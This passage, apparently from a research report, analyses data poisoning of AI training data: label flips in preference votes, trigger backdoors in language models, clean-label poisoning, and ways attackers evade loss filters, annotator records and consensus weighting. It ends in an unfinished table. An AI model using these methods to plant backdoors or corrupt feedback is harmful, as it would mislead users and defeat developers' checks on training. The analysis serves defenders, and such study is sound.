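
Hillel and colleagues found some evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. In one test, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones (about 1% of the total), and the attack succeeded 73% of the time, compared with a baseline of 34%. They conclude in their poster that the effect depends on the absolute amount of malicious feedback and that ordinary data don't weaken it.

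The best-known evidence comes from a different stage of training called pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The goal was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

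The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

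Whether extra data raise the number of flips an attacker needs depends on what the data contain. This explains why these results differ from the earlier analysis of preference labels, in which doubling the dataset roughly doubled the number of flips needed. In the spam example, 61 flips were enough to take over one sender's 120 messages. Adding a million messages from other senders wouldn't change that number, but adding 120 more from the same sender would raise it to 121.

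A backdoor with a rare trigger is like a sender whom nobody else has labelled. No clean document contains the trigger, so adding clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. In the fine-tuning experiments, the team always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the rest of the clean data consisted of harmless instructions. Increasing the data a hundredfold therefore didn't increase the evidence against the backdoor a hundredfold.

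The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general-purpose dataset, so they probably contained little about the attacker's claims either. In a real product, other users' votes would dilute an attack more on some subjects than on others. Hardly anyone asks about wags, and 100 votes might be all the feedback the developer ever receives on them. An attacker targeting answers about the Federal Reserve would have to compete with votes from the many people who ask about it. The easiest subjects to attack are therefore those the fewest people would ask about. This limits the harm, though a small company or a little-known software library could still be a worthwhile target.

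Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help explain why backdoors and other kinds of poisoning behave differently. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a small model that an attacker poisons by adding a trigger to some items and changing their labels. An attacker with fewer poisoned items can compensate with a stronger trigger. If the share of poisoned items falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times stronger in one that learns its own features, as modern networks do. An attacker who only flips labels has no trigger to strengthen, and the coin-flip prompt can't serve as one because the attacker wants the false claim to appear without it.

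For broad damage, the share appears to matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data, ε, increased. The loss of quality was approximately

C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory, a is 2, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. They compared models that had trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with the share, and the measurements alone can't separate the two.

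There are other reasons to be careful about applying the 250-document figure to votes. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and the attacker could write anything in them, whereas a vote adds a single judgement about text that the model produced. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to labelling, but the attacker still supplied the harmful answers rather than just voting on them.

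False votes may have an advantage over poisoned pretraining data because they enter near the end of training, which leaves fewer later stages to weaken their effect before release. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. The effect of false votes might still fade at the next update if the developer trains on fresh votes, in which case the attacker would have to keep voting.

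## Why are targeted flips hard to detect?

Targeted flips are hard to detect because they are few and affect only one slice of the data, while most routine checks average over the whole dataset. A defender can check the model's overall scores, each annotator's record, and individual labels, but the chance of finding the attack in any of them depends heavily on whether the defender already suspects the right topic.

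### The model's overall scores

An effective broad attack is obvious from the model's error rate. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, trained simple classifiers on 100 items from each of three datasets and chose the flips that would do the most general damage. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer records, 4.5 on spam and 6 on handwritten digits. The 70 targeted flips in the earlier spam example would barely change the error rate.

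An overall score can also hide a change when gains on some items offset losses on others. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 preference pairs, flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and trained a reward model on the result. On test pairs where the better answer was short, the model's accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 58.5% for a model trained on the original labels. On pairs where the better answer was long, its accuracy was slightly higher than the other model's, at 44.9% against 41.8%. A test with equal numbers of each kind of pair would have shown an overall drop of less than three points.

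A good test score is weak evidence that the labels are clean, because even widespread mislabelling can go unnoticed if the errors are random. When Yang and colleagues randomly mislabelled up to 30% of the training data, accuracy barely fell. With 30% of the labels wrong, reversing one of the model's mistakes on film reviews took an average of only about two relabelled items, though some of those mistakes may already have been borderline.

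### An annotator's record

When several annotators label the same items, the developer can count how often each one disagrees with the others. But honest annotators often disagree on preference tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Newer figures are no higher. *HREF* (2024) recruited graduates with near-perfect approval ratings on a crowdwork site and found average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

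Suppose honest annotators disagree with the consensus on 27% of items. One annotator labels 1,000 items, of which 25 concern a topic the attacker cares about, and flips 20 of those 25. A flip adds a disagreement if the annotator's honest answer would have matched the consensus, and removes one if it would have differed. Each flip therefore adds 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 disagreements on average, and 20 flips add about 9.

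| | Honest annotator | Attacker | Normal spread (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on all 1,000 items | 270 | 279 | 14 |
| Disagreements on the 25 topic items | 6.75 | 15.95 | 2.2 |

The attacker's total number of disagreements is unremarkable, since about one honest annotator in four would have 280 or more by chance. In practice the total would be even less informative, because honest people differ in how often they disagree. OpenAI's second group of annotators, who had not taken its screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The difference between the two groups' agreement rates amounts to 47 disagreements per 1,000 items, five times the effect of the attack.

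Someone who flipped 200 of the 1,000 labels at random would have about 362 disagreements, more than six standard deviations above normal. The targeted attacker needs only 20 flips, which are hard to see in the total. Twenty random flips would be just as hard to see, but they would do almost no damage.

The attack is easy to see within the topic. An honest annotator would have 16 or more disagreements on those 25 items about once in 8,500 times. A defender who suspected this topic could flag anyone with at least 13 disagreements. That rule would catch the attacker 94% of the time and, in a workforce of 500 honest annotators, wrongly flag three or four people.

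A defender who doesn't know the targeted topic has to search for it. One item can belong to hundreds of possible topics, defined by features such as product, industry, language, tone and type of customer. Suppose the defender checks 10,000 topics for each annotator, and each topic covers 25 of that annotator's items. A threshold of 16 disagreements would then produce an average of 1.2 false alarms per honest annotator, or about 590 across the workforce. Raising the threshold to 19 would cut that total to two or three, but it would catch the attacker only about one time in eight.

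Knowing the topic raises the chance of catching this attacker from 12% to 94%, with about the same number of false alarms. Real searches would probably be harder, because the calculation assumes honest people disagree equally often on every topic. But the experts who compared research reports agreed more on law and science than on art and daily life, so an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes in art could look like an attacker.

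### Individual labels

A developer can also rank labels by how suspicious they look and have someone recheck the most suspicious ones. Three common methods are to flag labels to which the trained model gives a low probability (those with high loss), flag labels that differ from those of similar items, and use influence functions to find labels that make the model perform worse on a trusted set of examples.

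Comparing an item's label with those of its neighbours works well against crude attacks. The flips that do the most general damage tend to be on clear-cut items, far from the boundary between the classes, where the surrounding items have the correct label. When Paudice and colleagues gave each item the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the error rate under a 20% attack returned to about its original level on two of three datasets and rose only slightly on the third. They left to future work attackers who try to avoid detection or who coordinate their flips.

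A concentrated attack can make the same check favour the wrong labels. In the spam example, the attacker flipped 70 of one sender's 120 labels, so most neighbours of any message in the slice carry the wrong label. A neighbour check would tend to "correct" the 50 labels that were still right. Checking for high loss has the same problem. A model that has learned the slice's new majority gives "not spam" a probability of 70/120, or 58%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, so it is 0.54 for a flipped label and 0.88 for a correct one, which makes the correct labels look more suspicious.

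An attentive developer might still notice that a group of near-identical messages had such mixed labels. If the attacker flipped 110 of the 120, the group would look consistent, and the ten correct labels would look like mistakes. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes the equivalent attack on preference data, which reverses some or all of the labels on a chosen topic. Neighbour checks should work better against attacks that need to flip only a minority of the labels in a slice. In the earlier truck-sound experiment, for example, five of six truck labels were still correct.

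In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five data filters, including filters based on loss and on neighbours, against attacks designed to evade them. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class. Adding 3% poisoned data still raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks placed poisoned points close together, which gave each point near neighbours and made the model more likely to fit them. Two of the three attacks also used points chosen to have low loss once the attack had succeeded. An older attack without that precaution reached an error rate of only 10% against the loss filter.

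*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that such filters rely on poisoned points lying far from clean ones, which a careful attacker can avoid. Someone who only flips labels partly avoids this without extra effort, because the items are real. One of Koh and colleagues' five filters uses only an item's features, so flipping the label has almost no effect on the result.

However, the experiments by Koh and colleagues don't show that label flips pass filters more easily than other kinds of poison, because the attacks were broad and the attackers wrote the items as well as the labels. When they instead added real items with flipped labels, the attack was much less effective, and they concluded that strong attacks of this kind seem to need control over the items. The loss filter also worked much better when the attacker guessed wrong about how the defender would train the model, as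 an ordinary annotator probably would.

### Finding flipped preferences

The evidence on preference labels is less encouraging for defenders. Wang and colleagues flipped labels to make a chatbot's answers longer, then tried removing the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. This weakened the attack but also made the chatbot's answers more harmful, presumably because some of the removed pairs had been useful for safety.

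*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want to promote or demote particular outcomes. One of the simplest attacks it tests flips the comparisons that most resemble the target. In experiments on the safety training of LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. Defences designed for other kinds of poisoning barely reduced the attack's success.

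Min and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of ways to find individual flips. In addition to the dataset with flips that favoured longer answers, they created one in which 4.17% of the labels were flipped to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where guessing would score 50%.

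| Method | Flips favouring length | Flips favouring flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a trusted set | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 53.3% |

Influence functions were clearly the best of these, but to catch 80% of the length flips, the developer would also have to flag about a third of the unflipped labels. In this dataset, the developer would re-read some 5,500 pairs to find about 790 flips, or one in seven. For the earlier example of 30 flips promoting an accounting product in a dataset of 40,000 pairs, the same rates would give 24 real flips and more than 13,000 false alarms.

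The influence method also works best when the defender has guessed what the attacker wants. Min and colleagues scored 80% with a trusted set of pairs in which the better answer was also concise. When the better answer was long instead, the score fell to 20%, far worse than random guessing, because the flipped labels appeared to help the model. Trusted examples from a different dataset gave 62%. Around 50 trusted pairs were enough if they were the right kind.

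The team also asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught more of the length flips than either model, though GPT-4o was only about five points behind. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might do better.

Honest labeling errors make malicious flips even harder to find. When Min and colleagues applied the length detector to the original dataset, without adding any flips, human reviewers disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The detector is therefore useful for cleaning data, but if around 13% of ordinary labels look wrong to a reviewer, a few dozen malicious ones are hard to pick out. The flips in these experiments were also chosen only by a trait, whereas an attacker could choose ones that the detector was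 likely to miss.

Another approach narrows the search by looking inside the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) finds the preference labels with the largest effect on safety by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. This could help a developer who is worried about safety in general but has no particular topic in mind, though it would be less useful against an attacker promoting an accounting product.

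### Are other attacks easier to detect?

Targeted flips are harder to detect than data poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. But like targeted flips, backdoors and clean-label attacks leave most scores intact, and some of them are harder to find than flipped labels.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) describes a clean-label attack on preference data. One goal of the attack is to make an image generator draw bald men whenever a prompt mentions a CEO. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for honest annotators to compare. In each pair, one picture is clearly worse, and the attacker has subtly altered the better one so that the reward model's image encoder represents it as showing the target concept. This applies the feature collision method described earlier to preferences. The annotators correctly choose the better picture, and their labels train the reward model to reward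 baldness.

With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 96.9% of the time, depending on the goal and the model, although one of the six goals failed on one of the two generators. Standard measures of how well pictures matched ordinary prompts, and how much people would like them, changed by no more than 0.6%. Duan and colleagues had three new annotators judge each of 120 poisoned pairs, and the annotators gave the label the attacker wanted in 91.7% of them. When asked to look for anything odd, they flagged one pair in 120. The best of six statistical detectors found 23.8% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones.

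Relabelling is useless against an attack that plants correct labels, because a second annotator will confirm them. A flipped label is wrong, so on a task with clear answers, anyone who rechecks the item can see the error.

Injected preference pairs can also be hard to find. *Best-of-Venom* reports that adding poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data made a reward model favour the attacker's chosen answers 80–95% of the time. It also reports that methods for detecting poisoned data were ineffective. *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 language models, warns that a poisoned model may appear to work normally.

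| Attack | Overall scores | Relabelling the affected items | Testing the right slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad flips chosen to do damage | Fall clearly | Reveals the wrong labels | Unnecessary |
| Targeted flips on items with clear answers | Barely change | Reveals the wrong labels | Reveals the attack |
| Targeted flips on matters of taste | Barely change | Gives weak evidence for each label | Reveals a preference that might be genuine |
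| Backdoor planted with labels alone | Fall slightly | Reveals the wrong labels | Works only if the test inputs contain the trigger |
| Clean-label preference poisoning | Barely change | Confirms the planted labels | Works only if the test prompts contain the trigger |

Targeted flips are easier to find by testing than backdoors with an artificial trigger, because the attacker wants ordinary users to encounter the behaviour. Ordinary test questions on the same subject will therefore reveal it. They would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger, such as the faint wave pattern that made a classifier mistake trucks for deer.

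### Why relabelling reveals less about preferences

Some preference labels are easy to check. *RE-PO* (2025), which describes a training method that estimates each label's reliability, gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The answer marked as better began with the correct number but continued with a long string of unrelated text. The method gave that label a confidence of 3.7%, and a human reviewer could have spotted the problem at once.

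Most preference tasks have no such rule to check against. Suppose 1% of a dataset's labels are malicious flips, and a second annotator disagrees with one particular label. If honest annotators agree 98% of the time, as they might on obvious spam, the label has about a one in three chance of being a flip. If they agree 73% of the time, the chance is less than 3%. An attacker can reduce this chance further by flipping labels on close calls, where honest annotators are evenly divided. Wang and colleagues' attack already favoured pairs of this kind.

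The same problem affects annotators' records. The 27% figure above comes from comparisons between two people, and disagreement with a majority can be lower or higher. In the study of research reports, the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. On the rest, one expert was outvoted, so the average expert disagreed with the majority about 14% of the time. People agree much less about persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, barely more than chance, and about 35% of individual judgements went against the majority. These participants had all passed two attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason.

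The next table repeats the earlier example, with 20 flips among 25 topic items, at each of these rates.

| Honest disagreement with the majority | Topic disagreements: honest annotator | Topic disagreements: attacker | Chance of an honest annotator matching the attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.5 | 17.9 | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 27% | 6.8 | 16.0 | About 1 in 8,500 |
| 35% | 8.8 | 14.8 | About 1 in 110 |

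At 14%, a defender could search 10,000 topics for each of 500 annotators and expect almost no false alarms, so not knowing the topic would hardly matter. At 35%, even a defender who had picked the right topic would wrongly suspect four or five honest people out of 500. Attackers can therefore hide much more easily when the task is more subjective.

Manual screening can't reliably identify single poisoned preferences because, as Wu and colleagues argue, a strange label may simply record a strange opinion. But they are too pessimistic about whole slices, where individual differences average out. In the accounting example, 30 flips raised the product's record from 60 wins in 120 comparisons to 90. If a new group of honest annotators with similar tastes judged the same 120 pairs, the product would win about 60 times, give or take five or six. The developer would then know that something was wrong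 with the original labels, but not which 30 the attacker had flipped.

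## Does asking several annotators stop the attack?

Consensus labelling, which gives each item to several annotators and merges their answers, blocks most targeted flips if software assigns the items at random and few annotators are dishonest. It works much less well when annotators choose their own items. The usual refinement is to give more weight to annotators with good records, but this can help an attacker who takes the time to build a good record first.

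### What a majority vote buys

Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious and work together, and software assigns three random annotators to each item. The attackers then hold at least two of the three seats on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of items.

With five seats per item, they hold a majority on 0.1%.

Attackers without a majority can still decide items on which honest annotators disagree. Suppose honest annotators label 85% of items correctly and make mistakes independently. Two of them then agree on 74.5% of items, which is about the agreement rate on preference tasks. If one of three annotators is an attacker, the wrong label wins whenever either honest annotator makes a mistake, so the error rate on targeted items rises from 6% to 28% (1 − 0.85²).

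| Annotators per item | Items where attackers hold a majority | Error rate, all honest | Error rate, one attacker | Error rate, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 39% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% | 16% |

Most items have no attacker among their annotators, so the average damage is small. With three votes per item, this group raises the error rate on its targets from 6% to about 10%. In the earlier slice of 120 spam messages from one sender, the filter would train on about 12 wrong labels instead of seven, but the attacker needs 61.

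Voting doesn't change the share of annotators an attacker needs to take over a whole slice. Half the merged labels are wrong when half the individual votes are wrong. If honest annotators are right 85% of the time, this happens when attackers cast 41% of the votes, whether each item gets one vote or nine.

Asking several annotators helps more against attacks that need fewer flips. In the truck-sound experiment, mislabelling one truck in six was enough. If honest annotators never made mistakes, attackers would need to control 17% of annotators to do that with one label per item, 26% with three and 30% with five. The FLIP backdoor needed wrong labels on 1,000 particular pictures. If 5% of annotators were malicious, they would label about 50 of those pictures under single labelling, but would hold the majority on only about seven under three-way voting.

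All of this depends on random assignment. If annotators can pick their own items, two colluders can cast two of the three votes on any item they reach, so 122 votes are enough to flip 61 messages. Random assignment also gives less protection in a small pool. If each item goes to three random specialists, two colluders will hold a majority on 30% of items in a pool of five, compared with 1.6% in a pool of 20. These percentages treat each account as a separate person, so they understate the danger if one person runs many accounts (a Sybil attack).

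### Weighting annotators by their records

A majority vote treats everyone equally. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979 and still a standard method, estimates how reliable each annotator is and what the true labels are at the same time, without needing any correct answers in advance. For spam, it works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional label for each message, such as the majority vote.
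2. For each annotator, estimate two numbers from those labels: α, the share of spam they call "spam", and β, the share of legitimate mail they call "not spam".
3. Use everyone's α and β to recalculate the probability that each message is spam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label a message "spam" if its probability is above 50%.

Step 3 starts from the overall odds of spam. Each "spam" vote multiplies the odds by α/(1 − β), and each "not spam" vote multiplies them by (1 − α)/β. If an annotator's α and β are both 0.85, their "spam" vote multiplies the odds by 5.7. Someone who answers at random has no effect, because both ratios are 1. An annotator who reverses nine labels in ten has an α and β of 0.1, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite label, and a "not spam" vote multiplies the odds of spam by nine.

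The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability, works well against annotators who are unreliable on everything. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three votes per item, majority voting recovered 81.2% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2%, slightly more than majority voting did with five votes (87.3%). In *STABLEVAL* (2026), which tested up to 40% adversarial annotators, majority voting deteriorated sharply and Dawid–Skene had the smallest error.

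*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised the labels of up to half the annotators. Every method tolerated a few bad annotators, and the advantage over majority voting grew with their number. Dawid–Skene generally did better than the newer models with few bad annotators and worse with many.

### Spending a good reputation

The Dawid–Skene model estimates a single error pattern for each annotator across all topics. An attacker can therefore gain a high weight by labeling most items correctly, and that weight also applies to the few items they mislabel on purpose.

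Suppose an attacker labels 2,000 messages, half of them spam. They mark ten spam messages from one sender as "not spam" and label 99% of the rest correctly. Their accuracy is then 0.98 on spam (α) and 0.99 on legitimate mail (β), so their "not spam" vote divides the odds of spam by about 50. On one of the ten messages, two honest annotators who are right 85% of the time both vote "spam", which multiplies the odds by 32. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the message has a 39% probability of being spam, and the software labels it "not spam". A simple majority vote would have labeled it "spam". The model then counts the attacker's flip as a correct answer, which raises its estimate of the attacker's accuracy and slightly lowers its estimates for the other two.

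To succeed alone, the attacker has to be far more accurate than their colleagues, at about 97% overall in this example. An attacker could reach that on obvious spam, but honest colleagues would be more accurate there too. On preference tasks, where people often disagree, an attacker would find it hard to build such a record without seeing other people's answers.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this weakness on two real datasets. Annotators judged whether two product descriptions matched in the first, which had three answers per item, and whether tweets about companies were positive in the second, which had 20 per item. The simulated attackers gave wrong answers on a chosen 10% or 20% of the items and correct answers on the rest.

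Dawid–Skene was among the most resistant of eight merging methods when attackers answered everything wrongly, but among the most vulnerable to the targeted attack. Under that attack, its accuracy on the target items collapsed while its overall accuracy stayed high. Adding attackers generally raised overall accuracy because they answered the other items correctly. Dawid–Skene recovered somewhat when the attackers targeted a large share of the items, because the additional wrong answers worsened their track records.

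Two other methods resisted the targeted attack better. One was a neural network that infers the labels without giving each annotator an explicit reliability score. The other was a version of majority voting that penalises answers few others gave and judges annotators only on items where people disagreed. An attacker gets no credit for correct answers on unanimous items. Collecting more answers per item also made attacks less successful.

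A defender could estimate a separate error pattern for every topic, but would have few labels per annotator to base each one on.

### Attacks designed to beat the merging method

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out the best answers for a group of malicious annotators facing Dawid–Skene. Their attacker knows the merging method and every honest annotator's labels, and tries to maximise

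(number of merged labels changed) + λ × (sum of the malicious annotators' α and β),

where λ sets the importance of looking reliable. A program guesses the malicious labels, runs Dawid–Skene on the combined data, adjusts the labels in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. The resulting annotators agree with the majority on items they are unlikely to win and dissent where the vote is close.

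In a dataset of 2,134 photographs, 64 honest annotators judged whether each smile was genuine, giving about eight labels per photograph. Two malicious annotators who each supplied 250 labels changed the merged answer on more than 10% of the photographs. When 27% of the annotators were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the answers, while annotators who always dissented had little effect. On the tweet dataset, which had 20 labels per item, even the largest attack changed only about 2% of the answers.

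These figures somewhat overstate the damage because they count every changed label, and Tahmasebian and colleagues point out that some changes correct a wrong answer. The attack is also broad, so it shows how annotators can disguise themselves but not how little effort they would need to take over one topic.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, studied an attacker who doesn't know how the annotators' labels are merged. The attacker plans against a substitute method, such as Dawid–Skene, and hopes the attack will also work on the real one. They can choose which items to label, so they look for ones on which honest annotators disagree.

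In one experiment, five attackers each labelled half the items in a dataset. The table's last column gives the share of correct merged labels that the attack made wrong, averaged over eight merging methods.

| Task | Honest votes per item | Attackers' share of annotators | Attackers' share of votes | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Textual inference | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
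| Sentiment | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Product matching | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers' share of the votes explains much more of the result than their small number, which the paper emphasises. In the product-matching task, each attacker labelled about 4,160 items, while honest annotators averaged 142. Limiting the number of items per person would have made this attack much weaker.

The disguise also worked less consistently than the paper suggests. In a test on items with known answers, the attackers looked more accurate than honest annotators on two of the datasets, by 7 and 12 points, but about 9 points less accurate on the other two.

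Some annotators give scores instead of choosing a class. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on such scores. In one dataset, annotators rated the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, and the software averaged their scores, giving more weight to people who were usually close to the average. When 10% of annotators were malicious, or one malicious score for every ten honest ones on a text, the average squared error on the target texts reached 93.69, or roughly 9.7 points on the scale.

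Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The first sorts the scores for an item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages, so a few extreme scores affect only one group. The second removes the annotators whose absence would change the merged results most. It worked better in tests, but the defender must know that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are. Neither defence fully stopped the attack. With 30% malicious annotators, the first still left a squared error of 14.57 on temperature forecasts, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

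Preference scores can have a similar weakness. The NVIDIA dataset described earlier averages the three scores that agree most, which removes a lone outlier. But if three honest annotators score a pair −1, −1 and 1, and two attackers both give it 1, the three closest scores are all 1 and the preference is reversed.

All of the 2026 experiments above use annotators who label everything badly. Nobody appears to have tested a targeted attack on merged preference labels and then trained a language model on them.

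### What repeated labelling costs

Each extra vote costs about as much as the first but improves accuracy less. If honest annotators are right 85% of the time, it takes nine votes per item to bring the error rate of a majority vote below 1%. For a dataset of 40,000 pairs, that means 360,000 judgements instead of 40,000.

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the cost of repeat labels by predicting which annotators would be in the minority on an item and cancelling those assignments in advance. Blurred or ambiguous images, tiredness during a shift and differences in annotators' skill all helped to predict dissent. In simulations on images that a professional platform had relabelled, the method cancelled more than 35% of the repeat labels and kept over 99.9% of the majority verdicts.

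This saving could be dangerous during an attack, because Liao and colleagues measure success by agreement with the original majority, not with the truth. If attackers already dominate a topic, a system trained on past votes may learn to leave out the honest annotators who disagree with them.

Many developers have saved money by asking only one person to label each item. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote in 2022 that most of its comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor for this reason. A user's thumbs-up is also normally the only vote on that answer. Other projects, including NVIDIA's, collect several votes, but there seems to be no count of how many preference datasets rely on single labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that developers make very different choices about how many annotators to use and how to combine their answers, often without fully explaining why.

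### When the minority is right, or at least sincere

Majority voting can discard an attacker's label, but it also discards the labels of honest annotators who are in the minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

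Much of this disagreement was probably sincere. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed often highlighted the same words. Some pairs marked exactly the same text, but one annotator called it hateful and the other only offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to separate differences in values from ordinary noise.

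Attackers can also exploit disputed posts. At this dataset's disagreement rate, two randomly chosen annotators of the same post would give different labels about a third of the time. An attacker acting as the third annotator could then decide the result by agreeing with either one.

Developers can preserve disagreement between annotators by training on vote shares, such as 67% hateful and 33% offensive. But then an attacker's vote affects the label even when the other annotators outvote them. Training on vote shares also didn't improve accuracy in this case. The model was about 58% accurate on disputed posts whether it trained on vote shares or majority labels, compared with about 80% on posts where the annotators agreed.

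The choice of annotators can also change the result of a vote. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated five-person votes on whether answers were harmful. Restricting the pool to the most self-consistent annotators reversed the majority on 17 prompts, and restricting it to the least self-consistent reversed it on 11. An insider who decides which annotators stay on a project could therefore shift labels without changing any votes.

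On matters of opinion, even annotators with no connection to an attacker may have a reason to misreport their views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF combines preferences similarly to the Borda count, a voting rule based on rankings. Under this rule, people can sometimes get a result closer to their real views by ranking answers dishonestly. A method of combining labels that penalises dissent can't distinguish these people from attackers.

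### Several AI labellers are not several independent votes

Developers could get extra votes cheaply by asking several language models. However, the calculations above assume that annotators make independent mistakes, and language models don't.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, then k models are worth

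k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Eighteen equally correlated models would be worth 2.35, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. By a rougher estimate, which treats people as interchangeable, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

The nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent voters with similar individual error rates. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse, at 70.7%, because it rates a model that shares its mistakes with the others as reliable. On a separate test in which the models chose the better of two answers, the nine were worth only 1.99 independent votes.

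Using models from different developers as annotators helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

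None of these experiments included an attacker, but shared errors would probably help an attacker, because a misleading item that one model mislabels is more likely to be mislabeled by the others. Using a panel of models also wouldn't stop someone who edits the instructions they all share.

Unanimous votes are weaker evidence too. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and a pipeline that reviews items only when votes differ would miss those errors.

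### The strongest version of the defence

A developer can get more protection from the same budget by assigning annotators at random and adding votes only where they are most useful. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one such pipeline for labelling whether a model's answers were faithful to their sources. Two annotators first labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two labelled it.

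Suppose a developer applies this rule to 40,000 preference pairs and sends any remaining ties to trusted experts. The table assumes that honest annotators are right 85% of the time and the experts are always right.

| | Three votes on every pair | Two votes, then more if needed |
|---|---|---|
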